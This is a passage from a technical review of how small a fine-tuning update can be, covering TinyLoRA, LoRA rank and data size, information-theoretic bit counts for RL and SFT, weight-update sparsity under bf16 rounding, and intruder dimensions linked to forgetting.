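Training 13 parameters recovers about two-thirds of the 7B model's average gain, and training 196 recovers 87%. But the average gives small tests a lot of weight. AIME24, which has only 30 competition problems, counts as much as the much larger GSM8K, and its rise from 3.3% to 16.0% with 13 parameters amounts to about four more problems solved. AIME24 and AMC23, another short competition test, account for 6.2 of the 9.8 points gained.

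### Which model was the starting point?

The paper gives two starting scores on GSM8K for the 7B model, and the gain from training 13 parameters depends on which is used. The gain is 15 points from the 76% in the paper's text, but only 3.6 points from the 88.2% in its table of six benchmarks. Full fine-tuning also adds no more than 3.6 points to the 88.2%. The 3B model has two starting scores as well. The table lists 76.0%, but in one experiment the model gained over 10 points to reach 70%, so it must have started below 60%.

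Differences in the prompt, or in how strictly a program checks the format of an answer, can cause gaps like these. But the table may have a bigger problem. Morris and colleagues took its rows for untrained models and full fine-tuning from an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied RL to base models (models without instruction training). *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) gives independent scores for both versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

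| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Untrained Instruct", Morris and colleagues | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| Untrained base model, Kulkarni and colleagues | 88.0 | 64.0 | 32.7 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 40.6 |
| Untrained Instruct, Kulkarni and colleagues | 91.7 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Instruct with 13 trained numbers, Morris and colleagues | 91.8 | 74.6 | 27.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |

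The first two rows are close on most tests, and so are the last two. The simplest explanation is that the table compares a trained Instruct model with an untrained base model. If so, most of the 66% is the difference between two models that Alibaba released, and the 13 trained numbers added little or nothing to the average. The 196-number update would have added about 2 points instead of 13 points. Nobody has confirmed this inference from matching scores, and the two teams used different test software. Kulkarni and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which could have lowered the untrained Instruct model's scores but not raised them.

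This mix-up wouldn't directly affect the GSM8K runs, which are a separate experiment with its own baseline score. But the 91% reached there by training 13 parameters is about what Kulkarni and colleagues measured for the Instruct model without further training, so the update may mostly have taught the model to answer in the form the test expected. Training 120 parameters gave a score of 95%, higher than the baseline in either paper, so a small update probably improved the answers as well.

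Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra pre-training on maths, gives a cleaner estimate because its starting scores in the two papers roughly agree. Training 196 parameters recovered 29% of the gain, and training 392 recovered 70%. That is still remarkably few parameters for most of the gain, but many more than 13.

### What a handful of numbers changes

Morris and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters can help because the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. In their runs, larger updates tended to produce longer answers.

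Kulkarni and colleagues provide a more detailed test. They ran TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, with eight seeds for the smallest adapters and three for the rest, and scored each model in two ways. In sampling, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In greedy decoding, it always takes the likeliest token. The results for the Qwen2.5-7B base model after RL look very different under the two:

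| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | +6.9 | −1.3 | +6.9 | +0.8 |
| 16 | +12.7 | +0.5 | +14.3 | +3.7 |
| 256 | +15.6 | +0.2 | +16.9 | +3.1 |

The sampled scores rise by up to 17 points, while the greedy scores barely change. The untrained model's most likely answer to a school maths problem is usually right, and the update seems mainly to make the model give that answer more often. On MATH-500, training 256 parameters raises the sampled score to 60.4%, which is still below the 64.0% that the untrained model gets with greedy decoding. Training a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raises the sampled score to 72.0%, so the larger update must do more than make the model give its original most likely answer more often.

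Training just two numbers raised the GSM8K score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by 27 points from 41.5%. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from getting stuck repeating itself, which it often did under greedy decoding. Kulkarni and colleagues found the two numbers by search rather than RL. They scored each pair on 256 problems and used a statistical model to choose the next pair to try. This kind of search needs no gradients, but it is practical only when there are very few numbers to set.

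The two Qwen Instruct models had almost no room to improve, and training up to four parameters with RL changed their sampled GSM8K and MATH-500 scores by at most 1.2 points.

### Qwen, Llama and model size

Most of the striking results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same score. Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, while Llama needed about 500 to reach 85% and barely improved with fewer than five. Among 3B models with 100 trained parameters, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%.

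One possible reason is that Qwen saw similar problems during pre-training. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility, along with differences in design and in pre-training more generally. If Qwen was trained on near-copies of the test problems, a tiny update might only need to bring out answers it had already learned, and we could infer little from the results about maths that is new to a model. The TinyLoRA experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

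The gap also appeared in the independent test, where Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points from RL with up to four trained numbers. This isn't clear evidence that they need larger updates, because RL had few correct answers to reward. These were base models that solved only 1% to 5% of MATH-500 when sampled, and they trained on the harder levels of MATH. Kulkarni and colleagues also shared one list of numbers across the whole model, which Morris and colleagues had found less effective, when training few numbers, than giving each group of matrices its own number.

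Within the Qwen2.5 Instruct family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters, both in absolute numbers and as a share of their weights. They suggest that training a handful of parameters may be enough for many tasks in models with a trillion weights, which are far larger than those they tested. Like d90, the measure has the weakness of favouring models that start close to their peak.

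The results for the base models in the independent test do agree with this. With 16 trained numbers, RL raised the sampled MATH-500 score by 14.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.5 points in the 1.5B version. The smaller model trained on easier problems, so size may not account for all of the difference.

### Beyond maths

Morris and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to science or creative writing. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) has since applied the same method, TinyLoRA, to a very different task, changing how a simulated robot arm moves. The model, OpenVLA-OFT, has seven billion weights and produces movements from images and a written instruction. It is built on Llama 2, so this is also evidence from outside the Qwen family.

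Tcheng and Zhu wanted to make a robot arm carry objects higher without failing at its tasks. They trained the model controlling it on two of ten tabletop tasks and kept the other eight for testing. They trained only 256 parameters, using an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. The arm then carried a bowl 120 mm higher in one training task and 135 mm higher in the other, and succeeded 92% of the time. It also carried the bowl 74 mm higher in a task it hadn't trained on. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect.

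With only eight trained parameters, the effect was about 5 mm. This suggests that the minimum for this behaviour is in the tens or hundreds, though the robot could already do all ten tasks and only had to do them differently. The experiment did not test whether training a few hundred parameters could teach it a new task.

Success on the eight other tasks fell from 96% to 24% with the 256-number update, and to 11% with a 64-number one. Training only a few numbers therefore doesn't keep the rest of a model's behaviour intact, because they can still change the weights a lot. Tcheng and Zhu undid much of the damage by scaling down the update after training, which reduces its norm but not its number of parameters. A 256-number update trained with GRPO raised the carrying height by 65 mm but left success on the other tasks at 54%. Scaled down to 60% of its size, it still raised the height by 32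 mm, and success on the other tasks recovered to 93%.

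## When does a task need a larger update?

The smallest updates described so far changed how a model did something it could already do, such as solving school maths problems or carrying a bowl. None of them taught a model a new language or a new body of facts. The usual explanation is that a small update stops being enough when the model has to learn more information from the training data than the update can hold, since the update is all that remains after fine-tuning.

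### Counting the bits

In SFT, each token of an example answer carries −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token given a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one given 1/100 carries nearly 7. This is also the token's contribution to the loss. Thinking Machines put the usual average at around 1 bit per token. The total loss over the first pass through the data is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise all the answers. At that average, a 500-token answer carries up to about 500 bits, and 100,000 such answers carry up to about 50 million.

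In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, each answer gets a single score, however long it is. Policy-gradient methods multiply this score by a gradient that depends on the answer, which the model wrote before it was scored. Only the score therefore carries information about what counts as correct, and with two possible values it carries at most 1 bit. Thinking Machines note that other kinds of RL might extract much more from each attempt.

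The score often carries less than 1 bit. Morris and colleagues calculate the useful information in k answers to one problem as k × H(R), where the entropy H(R) measures how unpredictable the reward is. With 32 answers, this comes to 32 bits if the model is right half the time, 2.6 bits if it is right 99% of the time, and 0.4 bits if it is right once in a thousand tries. If it is never right, the answers provide no useful information for RL.

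The RL run on 10,000 maths problems described earlier could convey at most 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters could store 6 million bits, about 19 times as much. They apply the same reasoning to R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RL on 5.3 million scored answers, and predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

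These totals are upper limits, and they can be far higher than what a task requires. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, so the rewards could have conveyed up to 90,000 bits. Their 13-number update holds only 208 bits, so whatever it achieved required a tiny fraction of that limit. Counting bits can therefore show that an adapter has more capacity than a task needs, but not that a smaller adapter would fail.

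Morris and colleagues also hypothesise that RL did better than SFT with so few trained parameters because its training signal better separates useful features from accidental ones. In their account, an example answer in SFT mixes the method with accidents of wording and layout, and the model has to store both because nothing marks which is which. In RL, the features that lead to correct answers are consistently associated with reward, while the accidental ones cancel out over many samples.

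But their comparison changes two things at once. RL gives less information per answer than SFT, and it trains the model on its own answers instead of someone else's. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* helps to separate the two with an experiment. A "teacher" model first learned maths through RL with an ordinary LoRA adapter. A "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers, and training used the teacher's probabilities to correct it on every token. This signal is far denser than a right-or-wrong score, yet the student earned on average 10% more reward than the same kind of adapter trained directly with RL for the same number of steps. So a dense signal can work with a tiny update. SFT may need larger updates largely because the model has to imitate text it wouldn't have written.

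### Rank and the size of the data set

Thinking Machines tested the capacity argument by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 and comparing them with full fine-tuning. They searched for the best learning rate in each case. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at a shared rate would put one method at a disadvantage.

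The SFT experiments used a collection of instructions and answers (Tulu 3) and a collection of reasoning examples (OpenThoughts3), and measured loss instead of test scores. With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning after that, but less efficiently, so running out of capacity seems to slow learning rather than stop it.

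LoRA's performance depends on more than the number of trained parameters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, with 250 million parameters, did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, with 240 million. LoRA also lost more performance than full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over many examples, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines suspect that the product BA is harder to train than a full matrix.

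In the main RL runs, which used the Llama 3.1 8B base model, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning on both GSM8K and MATH. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves its maths, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. They then trained Qwen3-8B's base model on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mostly harder problems. Adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate, and they scored similarly on unseen AIME competition problems. The Llama result matters most here because of the doubts about Qwen in the TinyLoRA experiments. But all these RL runs used maths problems with checkable answers.

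Attempts to reproduce the findings have mostly succeeded, on a small scale. Hugging Face repeated Thinking Machines' rank-1 comparison on SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-weight model, and LoRA matched the training reward of full fine-tuning over 500 steps. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, which used Qwen3-4B, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both SFT and RL when there was little training data, and that its best learning rate was again about ten times higher than that of full fine-tuning. Baseten (2025) trained models to write up clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, so at 1 bit per token the answers would hold up to 30 million bits. This test supports a capacity limit in SFT, though it comes from a vendor of model hosting. The other two support the claim that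 LoRA keeps up when it has spare capacity.

### Where low rank falls short

Thinking Machines accept that LoRA does worse when fine-tuning resembles pre-training, with very large amounts of data. The main evidence comes from an earlier paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama 2 7B on code and on maths. It tested both continued pre-training, on billions of tokens of raw text, and instruction fine-tuning, on questions and answers. It scored code with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and maths with GSM8K.

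| Training | Tokens in the data set | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 20 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Maths, continued pre-training | 14.7 billion | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code, instructions | 73 million | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths, instructions | 103 million | 63.4% | 64.2% |

A rank-256 adapter was enough for the instruction data but fell short in continued pre-training, and the gap grew with more data. In maths, full fine-tuning scored higher after 4 billion tokens (22.4%) than rank 256 did at any point. We can predict this shortfall by counting bits. Twenty billion tokens at 1 bit each contain 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter for the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million parameters, which can store about 1.4 billion bits.

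It explains the instruction results less well. The code data needed a larger adapter than the maths data, even though it had fewer tokens. After four passes, rank 64 scored 62.4% on maths, close to full fine-tuning, but only 41.7% on code, where rank 16 scored 35.8%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English are closer than code to what Llama 2 had seen in pre-training. On a broad mixture of conversations and everyday language tasks, even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality. The amount of data seems to matter less than how much of it is new to the model.

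Training more parameters can also make the model forget more of what it knew before. After instruction training on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 50.9% for the model with a rank-64 adapter. The adapter had also learned less code. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when it fitted the new task equally well, though not in every case.

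*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes that this advantage comes from LoRA itself. Biderman and colleagues had compared LoRA and full fine-tuning only at the learning rate that was best for learning. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, and in the newer experiments some fully fine-tuned model always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The robot arm that lost most of its other skills after training on 256 numbers also supports the paper's view.

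### Eliciting and teaching

If new material needs a larger update than familiar material, it would help to be able to tell them apart. Test scores before fine-tuning can't distinguish them, because a model that has an ability but doesn't show it scores the same as one that lacks it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a model has to absorb. In the paper's terms, fine-tuning is elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already has, and teaching when it adds a missing one.

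Imagine two people with identical copies of a model. Alice has a training set of n questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's own predictions, so an answer the model expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, which improves the code for the next one. The total number of bits sent is

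MDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss in bits on example i, measured just before the model trains on it. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Some of those bits went on things that no amount of training would have made predictable. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model would need for n new examples:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test

L_test is the final model's average loss on unseen examples, so the excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits in the training answers that made the model better at predicting new answers.

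An invented example shows why this differs from comparing scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four choices each. Encoding a correct answer takes 2 bits if the model is guessing. If the final model gives the right choice a probability of about 93%, each answer needs only 0.1 bits.

- If the ability was already there, one example might be enough to show the model what to do. The first answer costs 2 bits and the other 999 cost 0.1 bits each, so MDL is 101.9.
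- If the model has to learn the task from nothing, the cost might fall in a straight line from 2 bits to 0.1 over the 1,000 examples. MDL is then 1,050.

In both cases, encoding the answers to 1,000 new examples with the final model would take 100 bits. EDL is 1.9 bits for elicitation and 950 for teaching, although the two cases have the same scores before training and the same scores after. With random answers, every example takes 2 bits both before and after training, so EDL is zero. It stays at zero even if the model memorises all the answers. Memorising took a great many free numbers in the digit classifier with random labels. EDL measures only what carries over to new examples, so it can greatly understate how large an update memorising requires.

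Elicitation needs few bits because fine-tuning only has to select among procedures the model can already carry out. Selecting one of 1,024 possible procedures takes 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues add that a single label can be enough to select the procedure. This is possible if the label is very surprising, but a yes-or-no label conveys at most 1 bit on average, as in the argument about RL.

Elicitation and teaching should also differ in how EDL per example changes with more data. With elicitation, it falls from the start, because later examples repeat what the model learned from the first few. With teaching, it can rise for a while. For example, if a task has 100 separate rules and each example illustrates one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see every rule once, and until then the model keeps encountering cases it can't handle. Learning the answer format obscures both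 patterns, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Their most convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which they first trained a model on a relevant skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that applies the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. Its tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

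The size of the update a task needs also depends on how many bits each trained parameter can absorb. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters start to perform worse than full fine-tuning above a threshold, which is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. By those figures, the elicited task in the example would need 19 to 190 trained parameters, and the taught one at most about 950. The taught task involves 500 times as much information but would need only 5 to 50 times as many parameters.

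This result is hard to explain if an update is just a container for information, because the limit should then be the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues leave open why the limits differ. The dimension-counting argument from the image experiments may help explain it. A random slice of weight space needs enough dimensions to meet the set of good weights at all, even if it then takes only a few bits to specify where they meet.

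The earlier *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) counted parameters directly, by training only a small, randomly chosen set of them. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters rose, across several model families, sizes and types of task. Measuring the share of the gap avoids the main weakness of d90. But the models had only been pre-trained, so some of the gain from the first few parameters may have come from learning the answer format.

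A small update can't elicit every ability from a model from 2025 or later, because the model lacks some abilities. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that SFT on only 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 32 billion weights. A rank-1 adapter also produced a substantial improvement at that size. With the same approach, the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the worked solutions. They presumably picked up the style of the reasoning without the skill. Similarly, adding a harmful ability that a model lacks should take a larger update than eliciting one it already has but hides.

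### Improvement without information

RL on random rewards is an extreme test of how much of an improvement comes from the model itself. A coin toss decides whether each answer gets a reward, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Some models improve anyway. Proposed explanations include that they saw the test problems during pre-training and that the RL method favours answers that were already likely.

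Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training, using newly generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorised. Early copies barely improved even when RL rewarded correct answers. Later copies improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Random rewards could also produce large gains once the model had started mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text. Two copies that both scored 3.5% before RL reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so models with the same low score can differ greatly in how much RL can improve them.

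In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a copy from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training on the same answers, with the same coin-toss rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the mid-training copy gained an average of 4.5 percentage points over 16 runs, and the earlier copy gained 0.6 over its 16. When the mid-training copy had written them, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Since the training signal was identical, the difference between the copies' gains must come from the models.

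The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. With random rewards, a mid-training copy's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but it never exceeded 23% without the instruction.

The largest of these figures come from the best of many runs, and average gains were much smaller where Mao and colleagues compared the two copies. Picking the most accurate of 32 runs also adds at most 5 bits of information about correct answers (2⁵ = 32), which is very little compared with a rise of 48 points. So the number of bits in a training signal limits how much the model can learn from it about which answers are right, but not how much the model can improve.

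### What a short description guarantees

A compact update has another use, which is that it can give a mathematical guarantee about problems the model hasn't seen. If someone can write an update down in C bits, it is one of at most 2^C possible updates. A bad update might do well on the training problems by luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of problems grows. With enough problems, it is unlikely that even one of the 2^C candidates has been so lucky. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* turns this into a formula for RL with right-or-wrong rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

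true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. The paper's maths set has 456,285 problems. With 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, an update of 5,000 bits would cost about 7 percentage points. An adapter with 3 million numbers, stored at 2.3 bits each as in the paper, would cost over 250 points, so the guarantee would be worthless.

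This is why the paper compresses its student so heavily. For Qwen3.5-4B, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the untrained model's accuracy in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and within 6–11% of what the student scored. Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave no useful guarantee, even at rank 1. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems.

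## What does the update look like when every weight may change?

The updates in the last two sections were mostly small because researchers had restricted training in advance. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, and its updates nearly always have close to full rank. Whether they look sparse depends on the training method and the number format.

### Sparse changes with full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of ten released models before and after RL. The models were trained with seven different algorithms. Three of these (PPO, GRPO and PRIME) are RL in the sense used here, where the model learns from answers it writes itself. The other four (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers.

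After reinforcement learning, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights. In the four models where Mukherjee and colleagues measured rank, the update matrices had 99.2–99.8% of the highest possible rank.

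Noise alone can bring an update close to full rank, and storing the weights in a coarse number format can also raise the rank. For example, if you add a rank-1 update to a matrix and round every entry, the difference from the original usually no longer has rank 1. So a near-full rank doesn't show that the useful part of the update needs many directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that changed, which they call a subnetwork. They repeated two training runs with all other weights frozen. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and 94.0% of their weights matched the originals' in one run and 90.5% in the other. But roughly 80% of each model's weights were frozen, and those match almost by definition. Of the weights that were free to differ, roughly 50–70% matched. All the weights matched when differences of up to 10⁻⁴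 were ignored, but that is ten times the usual tolerance, and loose enough that many trained weights might also match their untrained values.

Separate fine-tuning runs change many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other. If the two sets were unrelated, that overlap would have been 36.7%. When the data, the seed and the algorithm all differed, 59.1% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other (23.0% by chance), and 33.2% of those changed in the second run also changed in the first (12.9% by chance).

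Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of sparsity is training on text the model was already likely to write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, against 69.8% with the penalty). Some of these comparisons use released models, which may also differ in learning rate and training length.

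### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

All these models store their weights in bf16, where a weight has to move by up to about 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. Adam scales each step to roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for RL, a weight of 0.005 moves by about 0.000003 in one step, but it has to move about five times as far before its stored value changes.

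*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At each step of RL, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the same RL run of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model in four number formats. In 32 bits, 99.5% of the weights changed at an average training step. The share fell as the format got coarser, to 2.4% in FP16, 0.6% in bf16 and 0.07% in FP8.

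The small steps can still add up to a change in the bf16 value, because most training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and makes a new bf16 copy from it after each step. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a typical weight in Qwen3-1.7B takes 50 to 200 steps to change in bf16 at a learning rate of 0.000001. A released model usually contains only the bf16 copy, so comparing releases misses any movement too small to change the bf16 value.

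Two experiments confirm that rounding produces the sparsity. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32 bits and got models that performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate so that more steps were large enough to survive rounding, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

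Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ also inflated the share of weights they counted as unchanged. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are only 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in a PPO model and from 96.0% to 71.8% in a KTO model. Across the twelve models they list at this stricter tolerance, training changed 12–50% of the weights, compared with their headline figure of 5–30%.

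Zhu and colleagues instead used a test that counts any change in the stored bf16 value. They still found a large gap between RL and SFT:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL on maths | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL on maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL on maths | 91.7% |
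| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | long RL runs on mixed tasks | 36–38% |

Part of this gap may come from the learning rate, which Miahi and Belilovsky note is typically lower in RL than in SFT because large steps make RL unstable. In their tests, training broke down at rates above about 0.000005.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, since the 32-bit copy keeps the small steps. If a weight drifted steadily in one direction, its bf16 value would eventually change. A weight whose bf16 value is the same after thousands of steps must have received very small steps, or steps that mostly cancelled out. They believe the structure of the pre-trained model steers RL towards certain weights. In five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. In one block, 55–60%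 of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance.

Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. A small weight needs a smaller update to change its stored value, and all runs from one starting model begin with the same small weights. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance. When they scrambled two layers of a model without altering what it computes, the overlap with an unscrambled run fell to chance in those layers only. But scrambling a layer also moves its small weights to new positions, so this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

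### New directions and forgetting

The singular value decomposition, which LoRA-XS uses to choose its fixed directions, can also show how training has changed a matrix. The fine-tuned matrix W' has its own directions and strengths (the singular values), and comparing them with those of the original matrix shows whether training adjusted the old directions or added new ones.

Suppose the strongest singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are 10, 9 and 8, and an adapter adds a rank-1 update with norm 9.5. If the update points in a direction unlike any of the old ones, it adds a new direction that ranks about second in strength. An update with the same norm spread evenly over all 4,096 directions would have a strength of only 9.5/√4,096, or about 0.15, in each, and would barely alter the strongest directions.

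*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* calls such new directions intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the angle between each of the ten strongest directions in a fine-tuned matrix and every direction in the original matrix. They counted a direction as an intruder if it wasn't close to any of the originals. They examined RoBERTa-Base trained on six classification tasks, Llama 2 7B trained on code or maths, and an older Llama model trained to follow instructions.

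LoRA produced intruders in Llama 2 at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. At rank 2,048, the adapter for maths had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders, as did the common practice of multiplying the adapter by a factor that shrinks as the rank grows. Models trained with this scaling reached the same accuracy on the new task but forgot more.

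The number of intruders goes together with forgetting. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and lengths, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pre-training text. In Llama 2 the correlation was weaker, at 0.59. A correlation could simply mean that longer or harsher training causes both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also intervened on the finished models. They scaled down the strongest intruder in each matrix and left everything else alone:

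W' = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, σ is its singular value, and λ is the share of σ that remains. For a rank-256 adapter trained on maths, reducing the intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down old directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models.

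Intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning usually forgot more than LoRA after one task and had almost no intruders. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, the LoRA models gained new intruders with each task and lost their earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. The LoRA models with the lowest ranks had the most intruders and forgot the most.

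Full fine-tuning with RL seems to disturb the strongest directions even less than full fine-tuning with SFT. Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B models trained with RL and with SFT to similar maths scores. RL left the singular values almost identical to the originals and barely turned the strongest directions, while SFT changed both considerably more. They found the same pattern for RL in models trained to search the web or use other tools.

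Zhu and colleagues conclude that methods which concentrate training on the strongest directions are poorly suited to RL. In their tests, PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from those directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. But TinyLoRA, which uses only the strongest directions, improved maths scores through RL with a few hundred trained numbers. RL can therefore produce the improvement through directions other than the ones it changes when every weight is free.

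### Does distance predict a change in behaviour?

The sparsity figures also give a rough idea of how far the weights move. A weight whose bf16 value is the same before and after training has moved by at most about 0.4% of its size. So about 80% of the weights in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model moved no further than this during RL, compared with 0.6% during SFT.

The learning rate gives another estimate of how far weights move. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. If a weight moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step, it would travel 0.0012, which is 24% of a typical weight of 0.005. If the directions were random, it would end up about √400 × 0.000003 = 0.00006 from where it started, or 1.2%. Most weights probably end up nearer the lower figure, since so many bf16 values are unchanged at the end of a run.

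None of this shows how much the model's behaviour has changed. A direct measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The sum is over the possible answers y to a prompt x, and the result is then averaged over prompts. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model gives less probability to answers that were likely under the original.

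For a small update Δ, written as one long list of numbers, there is a simple link between the two kinds of distance:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

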